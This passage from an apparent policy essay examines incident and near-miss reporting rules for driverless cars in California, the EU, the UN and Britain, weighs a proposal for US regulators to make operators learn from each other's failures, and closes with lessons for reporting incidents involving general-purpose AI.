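Since 1 July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to write a notice of noncompliance. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the car appeared dangerous. Of the duties described here, this one is most likely to cover a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hesitating, but only if an officer sees it, because bus drivers and road workers cannot write notices. The highway patrol officers whom a Waymo tried to pass on Interstate 280 could have written one.

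The rules also let the DMV restrict a company without suspending its permit. The DMV can limit the number of cars, the area, the type of road, the weather or the hours, or require a test driver in the car. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can impose a restriction immediately, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving in November. The company can ask for a hearing, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have the restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has addressed the problem.

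The DMV can immediately suspend cars that are subject to an open federal recall of their driving software. This protects the public from a known fault, but it may also encourage companies to delay a recall until the repair is ready. Waymo filed its flood recall before it had a remedy, and regulators should want other companies to do the same. The DMV could reduce this incentive to delay by announcing that it will not normally suspend a company that reports early and restricts its own cars.

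California's Public Utilities Commission has separate requirements for robotaxi companies, which the DMV's rules leave unchanged, according to Inside Global Tech.

### The European Union, the United Nations and Britain

The European Union has formally required broader reporting since 2022. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, separates critical occurrences, such as collisions that injure someone, from non-critical ones. Non-critical occurrences include emergency manoeuvres that prevented a collision and anything else relevant to how safely the system drives. Manufacturers must promptly notify the authorities of critical occurrences and cover the others in a yearly report.

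If a manufacturer noticed that one of its cars had passed a stopped school bus, it would therefore have to include the event in its yearly report. That report could come up to a year after the event, which is slow for software that changes every few weeks. There is also little evidence of how well this requirement works, because Europe has far fewer driverless taxis than the United States.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, such as the one BMW offers for motorway traffic jams. Manufacturers must monitor incidents that the system causes in service and report critical ones, along with potential safety gaps, to the authority that approved the vehicle. The regulation largely leaves manufacturers to decide which incidents are critical, and the United States does not apply it.

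The UN's vehicle-regulation forum has also drafted a general regulation for automated driving that includes in-service monitoring and reporting, and planned to vote on it in June 2026. The lane-keeping regulation came into force seven months after its adoption. On the same timetable, the new one would not bind manufacturers before 2027.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires ministers to arrange to monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles and lets them demand information from the companies responsible. It covers traffic infractions as well as crashes. It also provides for inspectors who, like the NTSB, investigate incidents to reduce future risk without assigning blame. Most of the detailed duties depend on further regulations, and the government has planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

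Advice that the transport department commissioned suggests those duties could be broad. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Reed and colleagues, 2022) recommended collecting data on collisions, near-misses, dangerous violations such as running red lights, and lesser violations that obstruct traffic. It also recommended collecting reports from the police and the public, because a vehicle can't always detect its own mistakes.

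Perren and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could know before deployment how well the leading indicators would predict harm. They proposed collecting the data as early as possible and refining the indicators later. They also wanted the same measurements from human drivers, because a robotaxi's near-miss rate means little without a baseline. If ministers adopt this advice, Britain would collect data on both the near-misses that BMW's and Waymo's triggers are designed to detect and the confident rule-breaking that those triggers can miss.

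### What public reports leave out

Public crash reports contain no near-misses and give little detail even about crashes. In *Collision patterns and reporting blind spots*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to extract data from 970 collision reports that companies filed with California's DMV between October 2014 and March 2026. The reports combine form fields, tick boxes and free text, which makes them hard to analyse in bulk.

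The researchers could usually identify the general type of crash. In 27% of cases another vehicle ran into the back of a stopped autonomous vehicle, in 19% vehicles collided at a junction, and in 16% one was changing lanes or merging. On average the reports scored 0.97 for this broad context but only 0.48 for the detail needed to reconstruct how the road users had interacted. The language model may have overlooked some details, but with a gap this large, most of the missing details were probably never reported.

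The missing detail matters most in rear-end crashes, the most common type. If a report shows only that a driver hit a stopped robotaxi from behind, that driver seems to be at fault. An engineer would also want to know how suddenly the robotaxi stopped, whether it had a reason to, and whether other drivers had narrowly avoided the same crash.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential three parts of a federal report that an investigator would want: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operational design domain (ODD), and the written account of what happened. Waymo traced its school-bus fault to a particular software release, and outsiders can't look for such patterns if the version is secret. Tesla's written accounts in the federal database are redacted, according to Aleksandar Bauranov's essay in Issues in Science and Technology.

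The first report of a crash may also be incomplete or wrong, because a company has to file it before checking the facts. The company must update a five-day report if it learns something important, but NHTSA does not require it to look for new information.

### Bauranov's proposal

Bauranov's essay calls on American regulators to make all companies learn from each other's failures. Its main example begins with the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Eight months later, a Waymo struck a metal barrier during a turn, began to pull over with the barrier caught on it, and scraped five parked vehicles before it stopped. Both cars moved after a collision when they should have stayed still.

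The proposal has four parts:

- NHTSA would work with companies, academics and investigators to write a common taxonomy, so that everyone classifies the same event in the same way.
- When one operator's cars showed a dangerous behaviour, NHTSA could order every operator to test for it, correct it and prove by a deadline that it had done so. Congress would have to grant this power.
- Companies would report events without crashes, including emergency braking, sensor problems, unplanned disengagements and takeovers by remote staff.
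- Independent investigators would publish analyses of the most important incidents.

The second part is the most valuable. Waymo could learn about the Cruise accident without a reporting system, because it had been in the news for months and Cruise had lost its permit over it. But nobody was required to make Waymo show that its own cars would stay still after a collision. In aviation, the FAA issues airworthiness directives that identify an unsafe condition and require each airline to show that it has dealt with it.

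Much would depend on how broadly NHTSA described the condition. If it had ordered companies in late 2023 to make sure their cars didn't drive off with a pedestrian underneath, Waymo could have complied and still dragged the barrier. An order not to move after a collision without knowing what the car had hit would have covered both events and left engineers free to decide how to check. But a very broad order might make cars stop in a live traffic lane after every scrape, which is what firefighters in San Francisco complained about.

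NHTSA's July letter on emergency scenes was a partial step in this direction because the agency addressed developers as a group instead of pursuing one company's defect. Legislators then introduced a bill that would set enforceable standards for how driverless cars deal with emergency crews.

Bauranov's list of reportable events should also include dangerous violations of traffic law, as Perren and colleagues recommended for Britain. Otherwise it could miss cases like most of Waymo's school-bus and freeway events, in which the cars kept driving without any emergency braking, disengagement or remote takeover that the company has disclosed.

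### Objections

A detailed account of a near-miss could reveal trade secrets, such as what a company's sensors can detect or how its software plans. Airlines deal with this by pooling their data and removing names. Removing names would do little to protect robotaxi companies while Waymo provides more than 95% of American robotaxi rides, as Bauranov estimates, because readers would guess whose car it was. But other operators mostly need to know what the car did and in what situation. A report that a car moved off while a school bus still had its stop arm out reveals nothing about the code, and a bystander could have filmed the event. NHTSA could publish such descriptions and keep the technical data confidential.

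Companies also worry that a report will become evidence against them. If a car later injures someone in similar circumstances, the victim's lawyers can use the near-miss report to show that the company knew of the danger. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines incident reporting in nine American industries and finds that fear of liability is among the most common reasons for not reporting. In one survey it cites, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file reports if courts could not obtain them.

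A legislature could bar lawyers from using a company's confidential report as an admission while still letting them demand the car's logs and video. Aviation's reporting system works similarly, because the FAA can still pursue a mistake it learns about from another source. Protection should not cover a company that reports a hazard and then does nothing about it, or companies could file reports instead of making repairs.

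A third worry is that companies will look less hard for dangerous events. If two fleets each have 100 such events in a year, and one company finds 90 while the other finds 30, the less careful company appears three times as safe. Wei and Heim cite research showing that firms sometimes keep fewer records if they expect opponents to use them in court.

Regulators can answer this by checking how companies look for events as well as what they report. They could require certain triggers, audit a random sample of recordings, and compare each company's list with police notices, school-bus cameras and public complaints. A company that found every event in those outside sources should get credit, even though finding them raises its reported total.

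Near-miss reports could also overwhelm both companies and NHTSA. NHTSA expects about 5,425 ADS crash reports a year and estimates that each takes two hours to prepare, at an average labour cost of $126 an hour. If there were 11 near-misses for every crash, as in the 100-Car study of human drivers, companies would file about 60,000 more reports a year, costing roughly $15 million. NHTSA would need five or six full-time staff to spend ten minutes reading each one. The agency lost a quarter of its staff in 2025, according to Bauranov.

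But most near-misses don't need a two-hour report. A company's software could submit the time, place, speeds and distances automatically, and its staff could write full accounts of only the worst cases. If those were one in 20, the written reports would cost about $750,000 a year. California has gone partway by having companies submit spreadsheets through an online portal. The regulator would still have to decide which cases are worst, and a formula based on braking or distance would underrate many errors that a car makes without hesitating. The regulator should therefore require a full account of certain violations, such as passing a stopped school bus, even if the car drove smoothly.

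Finally, companies may define the same event differently, as they did with disengagements. Vague rules also help companies that want to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe an episode in which car manufacturers told NHTSA that problems were unrelated to safety, and one of them later issued a recall for the same problems.

Precise definitions can contain loopholes too. Some American states exempted companies from reporting data breaches if the stolen data was encrypted, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13%.

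Regulators can reduce disagreement by defining events by what an observer could see, such as a car moving between cones into a closed lane, rather than by whether the company thinks its system failed. But a fixed list will always leave out surprises, so the rules also need a general category for dangerous behaviour that nobody anticipated. Companies will interpret that category differently at first. NHTSA could publish examples and add common events to the fixed list as it learns about them. Bauranov proposes similar updates to the taxonomy.

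### Lessons for other AI systems

Wei and Heim wrote their study for general-purpose AI systems, such as large language models. They conclude that one reporting system can rarely serve both learning and punishment, because people won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Most of the industries they studied use several systems. The law usually requires companies to report serious harm to a regulator, while near-misses more often go to voluntary schemes, which work best if the people who report face no penalty. Wei and Heim also recommend letting users, employees and outside experts report, since no single group sees every failure.

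Copying aviation's scheme may not be enough. American railways set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information, and their products can cause harm in many industries at once. When Wei and Heim reviewed the field in 2025, there was still no agreed definition of an AI incident. They did not compare the costs of incident reporting with its benefits, and they accept that other forms of regulation might achieve the same goals better.
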